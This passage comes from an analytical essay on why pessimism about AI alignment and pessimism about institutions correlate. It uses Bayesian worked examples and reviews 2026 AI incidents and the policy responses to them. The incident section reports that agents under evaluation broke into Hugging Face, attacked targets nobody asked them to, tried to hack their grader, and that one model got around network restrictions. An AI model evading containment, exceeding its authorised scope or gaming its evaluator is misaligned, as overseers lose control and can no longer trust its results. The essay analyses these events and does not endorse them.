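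If a forecaster's credence in a fast takeoff is *f*, the probability of hard alignment is 0.3 + 0.5*f* and the probability of an adequate response is 0.6 − 0.5*f*, so the two always add up to 0.9. Among forecasters who accepted the table and differed only about *f*, pessimism about alignment and pessimism about institutions would be perfectly correlated.

Little of this association would show up within one person's beliefs. If the first forecaster learned for certain that alignment was hard, her probability of an adequate response would drop only from 0.15 to 0.12, because she was already nearly sure of a fast takeoff. A survey could therefore find a strong association across people who each say, almost correctly, that they see little connection between the two questions.

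Carlsmith suggested that a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky simply being right about things might link the steps of his argument. But he added that how easy alignment is in absolute terms seems unrelated to the quality of society's response. A training method that produces scheming AIs does so however fast AI progresses. The 0.8 and 0.3 in the table therefore make most sense if "hard" means too hard to solve with the attempts available.

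The speed of progress may still affect how hard the scientific problem of alignment is. If abilities jump, the first dangerous AI will differ greatly from every AI that researchers have been able to study, and methods that worked on earlier systems may not work on it.

The institutional row is also open to question. A slow takeoff gives more companies and countries time to catch up with the leaders, and it lets the public get used to each new kind of misbehaviour. Someone who expects these effects might put the chance of an adequate response at 0.3 regardless of takeoff speed. Their beliefs about takeoff would then affect their view of alignment but not their view of institutions.

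### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued for years about how fast AI will take off. In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. AI would transform ordinary life before it became overwhelming, and there would be many occasions for things to go visibly wrong. Yudkowsky expects AI to have much less effect on the economy before it becomes dangerous, which would leave fewer such occasions.

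When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021, they struggled to find a near-term question they disagreed about. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had reached it.

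The result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, which is modest support. It is also stronger evidence about how fast AI was improving than about whether it improves in jumps, since smooth progress can be very fast.

More recent evidence points to acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has reasons to describe its products as powerful, but the company also let METR inspect its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and researchers there thought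 help from AI explained much of the change.

METR's estimate covers a single company and the kind of task that suits AI best. A doubling of pace within a year is also compatible with both men's views, because Christiano expects progress to speed up too. Suppose the second forecaster still thinks this evidence is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast. His probability of a fast takeoff rises from 10% to about 18%, his probability of hard alignment rises from 0.35 to 0.39, and his probability of an adequate response falls from 0.55 to 0.51. A measurement of how quickly AI improves at programming and similar work has made him slightly more pessimistic about governments.

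### COVID-19 as a precedent

The most specific historical argument that people will waste warnings about AI comes from Soares (2022), *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Soares calls the COVID-19 pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risk, and he predicted that governments would waste it and would not stop gain-of-function research. He says that in early 2021 he told people in the effective altruism movement to do everything they could to improve government policy on pandemics, as practice for AI. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to use their money and careers, and many of them worry about both dangers. He thought pandemics were a much easier case than AI, partly because public money pays for many of the laboratories. By 2022 he concluded that the effort had achieved approximately nothing.

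He considered two replies. The first was that AI might need only small or simple interventions from governments, a view he said he didn't understand. The second was that perhaps sensible advisers were too junior in 2021 and would have more influence in 20 years. He had some sympathy with the second but wanted to know why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041.

Commenters challenged both the facts and the inference. One said that Congress had dropped $30 billion of pandemic funding from a spending plan, and another answered that it had approved smaller sums and that even a few billion would be a significant win. Someone who had worked on policy in Britain came away thinking that influencing the government was easy and neglected. Another commenter listed dangers that governments had taken seriously, including terrorism after 11 September 2001, the Y2K bug, asteroids, and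 loose nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. This commenter argued that governments respond better when the harm is sudden, decision-makers are personally at risk, and ways to respond already exist.

A defender of Soares replied that his argument rests on the difficulty of controlling AI, not on an assumption that governments always fail. On this reading, Soares thinks the problem is harder than anything governments have achieved, so relying on them makes sense only if somebody can get a government to perform better than any ever has. By that reasoning, it is bad news when governments fall short of their usual standard on an easier problem, right after a disaster. The commenter also quoted Yudkowsky, who argued that nuclear weapons were an easier case because they don't produce streams of gold and then, past some unpredictable point, destroy the world.

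COVID-19 is an awkward test of the chain, however. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or animals. If it came from animals, a ban on gain-of-function research was never the obvious response, so the apparent failure to respond may partly reflect disagreement about the cause. The pandemic was also a catastrophe in its own right, and governments did some things very well, such as helping companies deliver vaccines in under a year.

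American policy on gain-of-function research has also changed more than Soares expected in 2022, and it had changed before then. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories in which nobody fell ill, the government stopped funding some of these experiments until December 2017. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order ending federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspending it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy.

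Soares bet that no conclusive worldwide stop would come, and he is still winning. But "approximately nothing" no longer fairly describes the American response. The delay may be the most worrying part for AI, since the order came five years after the pandemic began. A response that took five years would be tolerable in a slow takeoff but useless in a fast one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, made sacrifices for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The event came before the danger point, as the first step requires, and without a trillion-dollar disaster.

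People disagree about whether the incident showed misalignment. OpenAI said it occurred in a test that prompts models to pursue advanced hacking, so a less worried observer could conclude that the agents went too far in following their instructions in a poorly contained test environment. Amodei rejects that reading. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He also says it would be a mistake to blame one company, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

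Soares had predicted that people would excuse this kind of failure by saying the system was too stupid. Amodei instead concluded that a smarter system would have been worse.

OpenAI's own measures fit both readings. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November safety statement, says the company concluded that it can't rely on isolation alone to contain very capable models. OpenAI has cut its training environments off from the live internet, added further layers of isolation, and built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These are tools for containing a misaligned AI. The company also now requires safety cases with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

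### What the laboratories did

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company paused training again in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. In a November statement, OpenAI described another incident, on 20 September, in which a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

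At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. That doesn't fit Soares's picture of the endgame, because at least this once a company held back a model it had strong commercial reasons to release.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down and proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

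Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

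On 30 November Anthropic also announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

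The announcement contrasts with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause even without a significant lead. Nine months later, the company delayed a model although rivals were close behind. Anthropic was more cautious in November than its written promises required, but nothing obliges it to do the same again. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

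Outsiders also can't check much of it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Even this critic believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, the company's products kept arriving on schedule.

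The pauses were short compared with the time that safety research might need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. If a dangerous ability was twelve months away at last year's pace, it is six months away at double the pace, and a six-week delay moves it to about seven and a half. Even this overstates the effect, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during the delay.

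### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

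The bill would probably not have covered the event that inspired it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. This is sensible, since companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting every instance to the government, but the agents at Hugging Face had left the test environment. Four months later, the bill was still in committee.

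The White House preferred voluntary measures. In late September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported in the same week that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Earlier in the year his administration had also opposed binding state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

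Some cooperation with China did follow. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents after President Xi's visit in September, and Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. Many pessimists would have called even this unlikely a few years earlier, though a hotline only helps the two countries talk about an accident and doesn't limit what either builds.

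The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July. Officials had planned the delay before the break-in, so it is weak evidence of how they respond to a warning. But it means some European rules will take effect after the period Amodei is worried about.

American voters may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It also says the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won six more governorships. But anger about data centres is partly about electricity bills and land, and politicians can satisfy it without doing anything about alignment.

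New federal laws would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would take about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as a chance to get light regulation that doesn't sacrifice innovation. Someone who expects alignment to be hard will see the same threat as what stops a warning shot from leading to the laws they think are needed.

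Timing is the other difficulty. Amodei's six to twelve months run from March to September 2027. Even if the new Congress moved unusually fast, passing the AI Kill Switch Act in its first month, and the president signed it, the department's rules would be due 90 days later, in about April or May, which is already within that period. Amodei was expressing a worry more than making a forecast, but a legislator who took his figure seriously would have almost no time to spare.

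### How the two sides read the record

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei treats the risks of AI as depending on the choices of developers and societies, and he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. But he wants laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. These laws would also limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement and block models whose abilities outpace their safeguards.

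Events since July partly support him. On the day of his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic had taken other costly steps besides its delay, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to working on safety.

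Some critics distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that suit it. UA.News also quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts this because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public. If Sacks is right, a laboratory's alarm is weak evidence that it has recognised a real danger. A delay that costs the company money is harder to explain as a bid for favourable regulation, although investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

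Soares's readers anticipated parts of this in 2022. One suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading laboratories to slow down without any change in policy, and might give safety researchers a couple of extra years. The laboratories did slow down, but only by weeks. Another reader's prediction market then gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. July 2026 looks like a good candidate, though Amodei had been warning about AI for years and is not typical of mainstream researchers.

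Mowshowitz, a pessimist, welcomes nearly all of the voluntary steps but considers them woefully inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports or audits without becoming any safer, and he asks what would make the rules effective. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from going further. They disagree mainly about the technical problem. Amodei believes that careful companies can build very powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei would find out in time.

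## Judging institutions by what labs do and what experts say

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how hard alignment is, and this also affects their opinions of the companies. A six-week delay looks generous if alignment is fairly easy and inadequate if it is very hard, so two people can agree on what a company did and still judge it differently.

The leading laboratories keep building more capable systems and put only a modest share of their effort into safety. This is unsurprising if alignment is easy, because there isn't much to be careful about, or if institutions are weak, because careless companies press ahead whatever the danger. It is surprising only if alignment is hard and institutions are competent. People who see this behavior and believe alignment is hard therefore have reason to think institutions are weak. This link between beliefs about two possible causes of the same observation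 is called explaining away.

### Why the laboratories are calm

Suppose Maria has a credence of 0.8 that alignment is hard, and Tom has a credence of 0.2. Both give 0.5 to institutions being competent, and both regard the two questions as unrelated. They agree that laboratories would press ahead with probability 0.1 if alignment is hard and institutions are competent, and with probability 0.9 in the other three cases. (These numbers are invented, as are those for Maria and Tom below.)

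| | Chance that labs press ahead | Maria before | Maria after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, competent | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.069 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| Hard, weak | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.621 | 0.10 | 0.110 |
| Easy, competent | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.40 | 0.439 |
| Easy, weak | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.40 | 0.439 |

Each "after" figure is the "before" figure multiplied by the chance that labs press ahead, then divided by the total of these products so that the results add up to 1. Maria's total is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.58. Her credence in competent institutions is now 0.069 + 0.155 = 0.22, and Tom's is 0.45.

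Maria and Tom started with the same opinion of institutions, saw the same evidence and agreed about what it meant, yet Maria now trusts institutions half as much as Tom does. She reasons, roughly, that the alignment problem is probably hard and nobody is acting as if it were, so the people in charge probably aren't up to it. Tom doesn't think the inaction needs much explaining.

Maria should also become a little less sure that alignment is hard, because the labs' calm is some evidence of safety even to a pessimist. Her credence falls from 0.8 to 0.69, and Tom's falls from 0.2 to 0.12. Maria's view of institutions now depends on her view of alignment. If she learned that alignment was hard, her credence in competent institutions would drop from 0.22 to 0.10, and if she learned it was easy, it would return to 0.5. Before she looked at the labs, learning either would not have changed her credence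 in competent institutions.

By the same arithmetic, beliefs about institutions can change beliefs about alignment. Suppose two people both assign a probability of 0.5 to alignment being hard, but one assigns 0.8 to institutions being competent and the other 0.2. After seeing the laboratories press ahead, the first lowers her probability that alignment is hard to 0.22, and the second only to 0.45. The first trusts institutions enough to reason that serious companies wouldn't behave like this if the danger were real. Most of us think this way about medicines. We haven't read the clinical trials, but we assume a pharmacy wouldn't sell a tablet that often killed people. Someone can become optimistic about alignment in the same way, without considering any arguments about neural networks.

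This is a reasonable way to learn only if the opposite observation would have moved Maria's credence in the opposite direction. She thought there was a 42% chance that the laboratories would hold back, and if they had, her credence in competent institutions should have risen to 0.88. The average of that figure and the 0.22 she reached when they didn't, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the 0.5 she started with. A person who would have dismissed restraint as a publicity stunt can't count the lack of restraint as evidence.

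Accidents have the opposite effect. Suppose AI agents break out of a test and attack a website, and the chance of this is 0.1 if alignment is easy and institutions are competent, and 0.9 otherwise. With the same starting credences as before, Maria's credence that institutions are competent ends at 0.45 and Tom's at 0.22. Maria already thinks alignment is probably hard, which would explain the attack, whereas Tom is fairly sure alignment is easy, so he blames the company. Something like this happened after the break-in at Hugging Face, when Amodei saw misalignment and less worried observers could blame careless testing.

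Explaining away makes the two pessimisms more likely to occur together when people judge institutions by their calm, and less likely to when people judge them by their accidents. The forecasts that show the association date from 2021 to 2023, when there was a lot of calm and few accidents. If explaining away contributed to the association, the association should have weakened since July 2026.

### Experts as witnesses

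People who can't judge the technical question may ask what the experts think. Suppose most machine learning researchers say that alignment is not very hard, and Maria and Tom each have a credence of 0.5 that the field is reliable on alignment. If the field is reliable, most researchers give the true answer with probability 0.9. If it is unreliable, most say "not hard" with probability 0.8 whatever the truth, perhaps because they make their living from AI or have never looked into the matter.

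On Maria's view of alignment, a reliable field would say "not hard" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. An unreliable one would say it with probability 0.8. Her credence that the field is reliable therefore falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.8), or about 0.25. On Tom's view, a reliable field would say "not hard" with probability 0.74, so his credence barely moves, to 0.48. Each of them judges the field's reliability partly by how plausible its claim seems, as a jury does with a witness.

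Distrust of the field then affects how much people believe it on other subjects. Suppose the same researchers also say that companies and governments will cope with whatever difficulty there is. Maria and Tom both start at 0.5 on this too, and each expects the field to be as accurate about it as about alignment. Maria's credence rises to 0.57 and Tom's to 0.65. The gap is small, but it comes entirely from their disagreement about a technical question.

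A third person, Priya, shares Maria's technical impression but trusts experts much more, with a credence of 0.95 that the field is reliable.

| | Maria | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, at first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The field is reliable, at first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Alignment is hard, after hearing the majority | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| The field is reliable, after hearing the majority | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
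| Institutions will cope, after the field says so | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Priya found the arguments as alarming as Maria did, but she ended up optimistic about both alignment and institutions because she deferred to the same experts on each. People who find the arguments this alarming can become pessimistic about both or optimistic about both, depending largely on how much they trusted the experts to begin with.

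### Modest epistemology

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues against Priya's habit of mind. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses the name "modest epistemology" for a family of arguments that warn people against trusting their own judgement when it conflicts with that of experts or the majority. The software developer Hal Finney, for example, proposed adopting the average opinion on most issues and departing from it only for good and convincing reasons. Yudkowsky heard what he takes to be the central argument for modesty from an Oxford effective altruist. If someone says something that seems wrong to you, you may conclude that they reason badly, but they can conclude the same about you, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which of you is right.

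Before 2015, Yudkowsky writes, AI researchers put plenty of effort into making systems more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful alignment work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it. Economists have a joke about this kind of inference, in which an economist refuses to believe there is a $20 bill lying on the street because somebody would already have picked it up. Yudkowsky thinks the economist would be right if the bill had been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours, where thousands of people must have seen it, but that a bill on a quieter street may well be real. When he asked roughly twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill, five said they had.

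Whether academia's neglect of alignment is a good reason to dismiss the problem depends on how well academia chooses what to study. Technical pessimists reject the majority view, so they need to explain why most experts are wrong. Institutional failure gives them a reason to think the field would sound calm even if the danger were great. Technical optimists already agree with the majority and need no such explanation. Pessimists therefore have more reason than optimists to read about failing institutions and to find the reading persuasive.

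Neglect of the alignment problem is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because competent scientists avoid problems they consider hopeless as well as ones they consider easy. Believing the problem is hopeless is a poorer excuse for a laboratory that builds the system anyway.

Later in the book, Yudkowsky tries to show that consistent modesty leads to absurd results. When someone suggested treating everyone's brain as a receiver of roughly equal quality, he asked why this person didn't then believe in God, as most people do. The person replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky concluded that even modest people trust their own reasoning somewhere. He adds that if the first superintelligent AI judged itself by others who have believed they were vastly smarter than any human, it would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient. He recommends instead using everything you know, including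 what you know about your own methods, and spending most of your time on the subject itself.

Yudkowsky doesn't recommend disagreeing with everybody. He once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, while his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise one. His script failed badly, and he has hesitated to disagree with her since. One reader of *Inadequate Equilibria* objected that modest people need not be inconsistent, since they can say that some kinds of belief call for deference and others don't. Most people probably do behave this way, but the objection doesn't settle whether "alignment is hard" is a belief that calls for deference.

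*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the other side of the argument, usefully distinguishes a person's own impression from the belief they hold after taking others' opinions into account. Priya's impression is 0.8 and her considered belief is 0.38. A survey that asks how hard alignment is may get either number from her. The essay's writer agrees, in the comments, that there is some risk if people give only their considered belief in public. If experts do that, each will count the others' deference as new evidence.

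### A field that expects to be fine

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, describes machine learning as a field much like Maria's unreliable one. In a mid-2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI turning out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. Bensinger thought the way researchers talked in public was wildly inconsistent with that figure. He doubts that most of them had reasons to think the risk was very small. He thinks they assumed by default that things would go well and saw no need to change anything without overwhelming evidence to the contrary, which would make them sound calm whether or not alignment is hard.

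He suggests four causes. First, researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. He quotes an old example of Yudkowsky's about a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineering plan assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Second, researchers wait for an unmistakable alarm that may never come, and nobody wants to be the first to look worried. Third, they treat future AI as more of the same. Fourth, they think about extinction abstractly, as if it were fiction.

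Every item on the list is a fault in how the field reasons or behaves, so a reader who accepts it will have less faith in the field generally. But one commenter explained the same calm differently, saying that many researchers don't believe abstract arguments can support strong conclusions about something nobody has built. On this view, they give a probability if surveyed, but the number doesn't reflect a settled belief. Such skepticism would make the field slow to notice a novel danger, but it would also protect the field from many bad theories. Both explanations fit what Bensinger saw, and which one a person prefers probably depends on how convincing they find the abstract arguments.

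### Polarization among people who reason well

In belief polarization, people who disagree see the same evidence and each become more confident in their own view. Psychologists have often treated this as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, argue that it sometimes follows from ordinary probability theory. They study simple networks of three variables: a hypothesis, some evidence and one further factor. People agree on how the variables affect each other and differ only in their starting beliefs. If every influence on the evidence runs through the hypothesis, their beliefs must all move in the same direction. If the further factor affects the evidence by another route, their beliefs can move in opposite directions.

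Maria and Tom's case has such a route, because the difficulty of alignment affects what laboratories do directly, rather than through the competence of institutions. In the first example both lost trust in institutions, Maria more than Tom, but a small change makes their views move in opposite directions. Carlsmith thinks that foolish institutions are sometimes too cautious, so suppose weak institutions would let the laboratories press ahead only 60% of the time, whatever the danger. Maria's credence that institutions are competent then falls to 0.30, while Tom's rises to 0.55. Tom now takes the laboratories' decision to press ahead as a sign that sensible people are developing a safe technology.

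Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of their original view. Each participant may have believed that most experts leaned the other way and that researchers tend to find what they expect, which would have given them grounds to discount the unwelcome study. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, a supporter who starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime ends up about 88% confident, and an opponent who starts at 20% ends up at about 12%. They don't claim this is what happened, since nobody knows what the participants assumed.

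They suggest a similar explanation for an experiment on nuclear power, which is closer to the arguments about AI warning shots. Supporters and opponents read about a real breakdown that the operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it wasn't. People who expect breakdowns in any plant will judge this one by whether the safeguards worked, while people who think a safe plant wouldn't break down at all will take it as proof of danger.

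In 20,000 simulations of each setup, with randomly chosen probabilities, two simulated people who agreed about how the evidence arises but had different starting beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the setup. So polarization between people who agree in this way is uncommon, but not extremely rare.

They then recruited 417 people online and asked each to diagnose a patient who had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was, and that one class was more likely. Participants said how confident they were about the class, saw two conflicting test results, and answered again. In the polarization condition, one test pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class, so it made sense to dismiss the test for the rare disease and become more confident. In the moderation condition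 it made sense to become less confident, and in the control condition the tests should have cancelled out.

Among participants who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% in the control condition. The results were in the same direction for those who didn't have to choose, but the most common response in their polarization condition was to become less certain (40%), which is the wrong answer. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support". They show that people's starting beliefs affect how they handle conflicting evidence, roughly as probability theory recommends, but that many people don't respond as it recommends. The participants also had no stake in the invented diseases, whereas most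 people who argue about AI have a stake in the subject.

John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky (2016) applied the same sort of model to a question people do care about. In 2013 they surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians about their support for free markets, their trust in climate scientists and their beliefs about the climate. They showed some of the participants a text and graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The message worked in one respect, since the average estimate of the scientific consensus was 57% among those who hadn't seen it and 91% among those who had.

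Hearing about the scientific consensus affected belief in human-caused warming differently in the two countries. In Australia, strong supporters of free markets, who were the most doubtful at first, moved most towards accepting it. In the United States, a small group of very strong supporters moved away from it and also trusted climate scientists less. Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a model to each country's answers, looking at people who rejected human-caused warming and distrusted climate scientists. They estimated how likely these people thought scientists were to agree on human-caused warming even if it were false. The estimate was 0.84 for the Americans and 0.48 for the Australians. The Americans in this group expected scientists to agree whether or not it was true, so hearing that they did agree only confirmed their suspicions.

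The evidence for a backfire is fairly weak. The three-way interaction between country, message and free-market views on belief in warming narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Cook and Lewandowsky compared people who saw the message with people who didn't, so they didn't measure changes in any individual's beliefs. Other researchers found in 2015 that a shorter message shifted American conservatives more than liberals.

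Even so, the comparison is uncomfortable for technical pessimists. The American doubters' 0.84 is close to the 0.8 probability Maria gives that researchers in an unreliable field would say "not hard" whatever the truth, and the doubters were wrong about the climate. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it could be rational to expect scientists to manufacture a consensus. Yudkowsky responds to this kind of worry by saying that cranks can misuse any rule of reasoning, just as programmers can write bad code in any language. That is true, but it means that explaining why experts might be wrong doesn't show that they are. The explanation has to be checked separately, for instance against the field's record on questions that have since been settled.

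### How surprising is it that laboratories press ahead?

All of these results assume that people agree about the chances. Jern and colleagues give an example of what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so she concludes that Smith is the better player and he concludes that Jones is. In the argument about AI, the number most open to dispute is the 0.1 chance that laboratories would press ahead if alignment were hard and institutions competent.

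| Chance that labs press ahead if alignment is hard and institutions are competent | Maria's credence in competent institutions | Tom's credence in competent institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 0.9, neither Maria nor Tom can learn anything about institutions from the laboratories' behaviour, so Maria has no reason to distrust institutions more than Tom does, however hard she thinks alignment is.

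There are decent reasons to pick a higher number than 0.1. Competent institutions act on the evidence they have, which may be misleading. If most experts say that alignment isn't very hard, a government that listens to them will let the laboratories continue. The fault then lies with the field, and it would be unfair to blame the government too. Modest safety effort might also be sensible while systems are too weak to do much harm, although that excuse has become less convincing since July 2026. And in a race, each laboratory may be acting sensibly given what it expects the others to do, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how well its managers would run it if the others stopped.

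People can also disagree about what they have observed. OpenAI held back a model in 2026 and Anthropic delayed one, and by Maria's own reasoning, such restraint should make her much more trusting. If she counts a six-week delay as pressing ahead, she is using a broader category and should admit that competent institutions would be more likely to fall into it. Expert opinion is just as unclear. It is reassuring if judged by what researchers do, but fairly alarming if judged by the 48% in the 2022 survey. Someone who relied on the survey could worry about alignment without thinking the experts were wrong.

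Finally, institutions can fail for many reasons, and the one that comes to mind first may be wrong. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that inadequacy analysis can produce "wrong guesses and false cynicism". He considers the simple explanation that babies went on receiving the harmful soybean mixture because their parents and doctors didn't care enough. Yet some parents drove for hours every month to collect the better mixture from a hospital in Boston. Somebody who saw only that most babies stayed on soybean oil would have been right that the system was failing them, but wrong to conclude that their parents didn't care.

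## General trust, question wording and selection

Explaining away starts with something people have noticed about AI, such as how calm the laboratories seem. But the two pessimisms could go together even among people who had learned nothing about AI. Some people trust authorities more than others do, whatever the subject. A question that sounds purely technical may be partly about institutions. And the people whose opinions get attention may not be representative of everyone who has one. The best available benchmark for these effects is the correlation of about 0.81 between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment among Carlsmith's ten reviewers.

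### Trust in the authorities

Psychologists have long asked the public how risky they find things like nuclear power and pesticides, and how far they trust the people in charge of them. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, how much they knew about each one, and how far they trusted the authorities managing it. Trust went strongly with seeing less risk when people knew little about a hazard, but had no significant connection with perceived risk when they knew a lot. This makes sense, since someone who cycles to work has their own idea of how dangerous cycling is, but hardly anybody can inspect a nuclear reactor, so most people go by whether the inspectors seem competent.

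Aligning superintelligent AI should be an extreme case, because nobody has experience of it. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, general trust could determine much of a person's opinion about the danger before they read anything technical.

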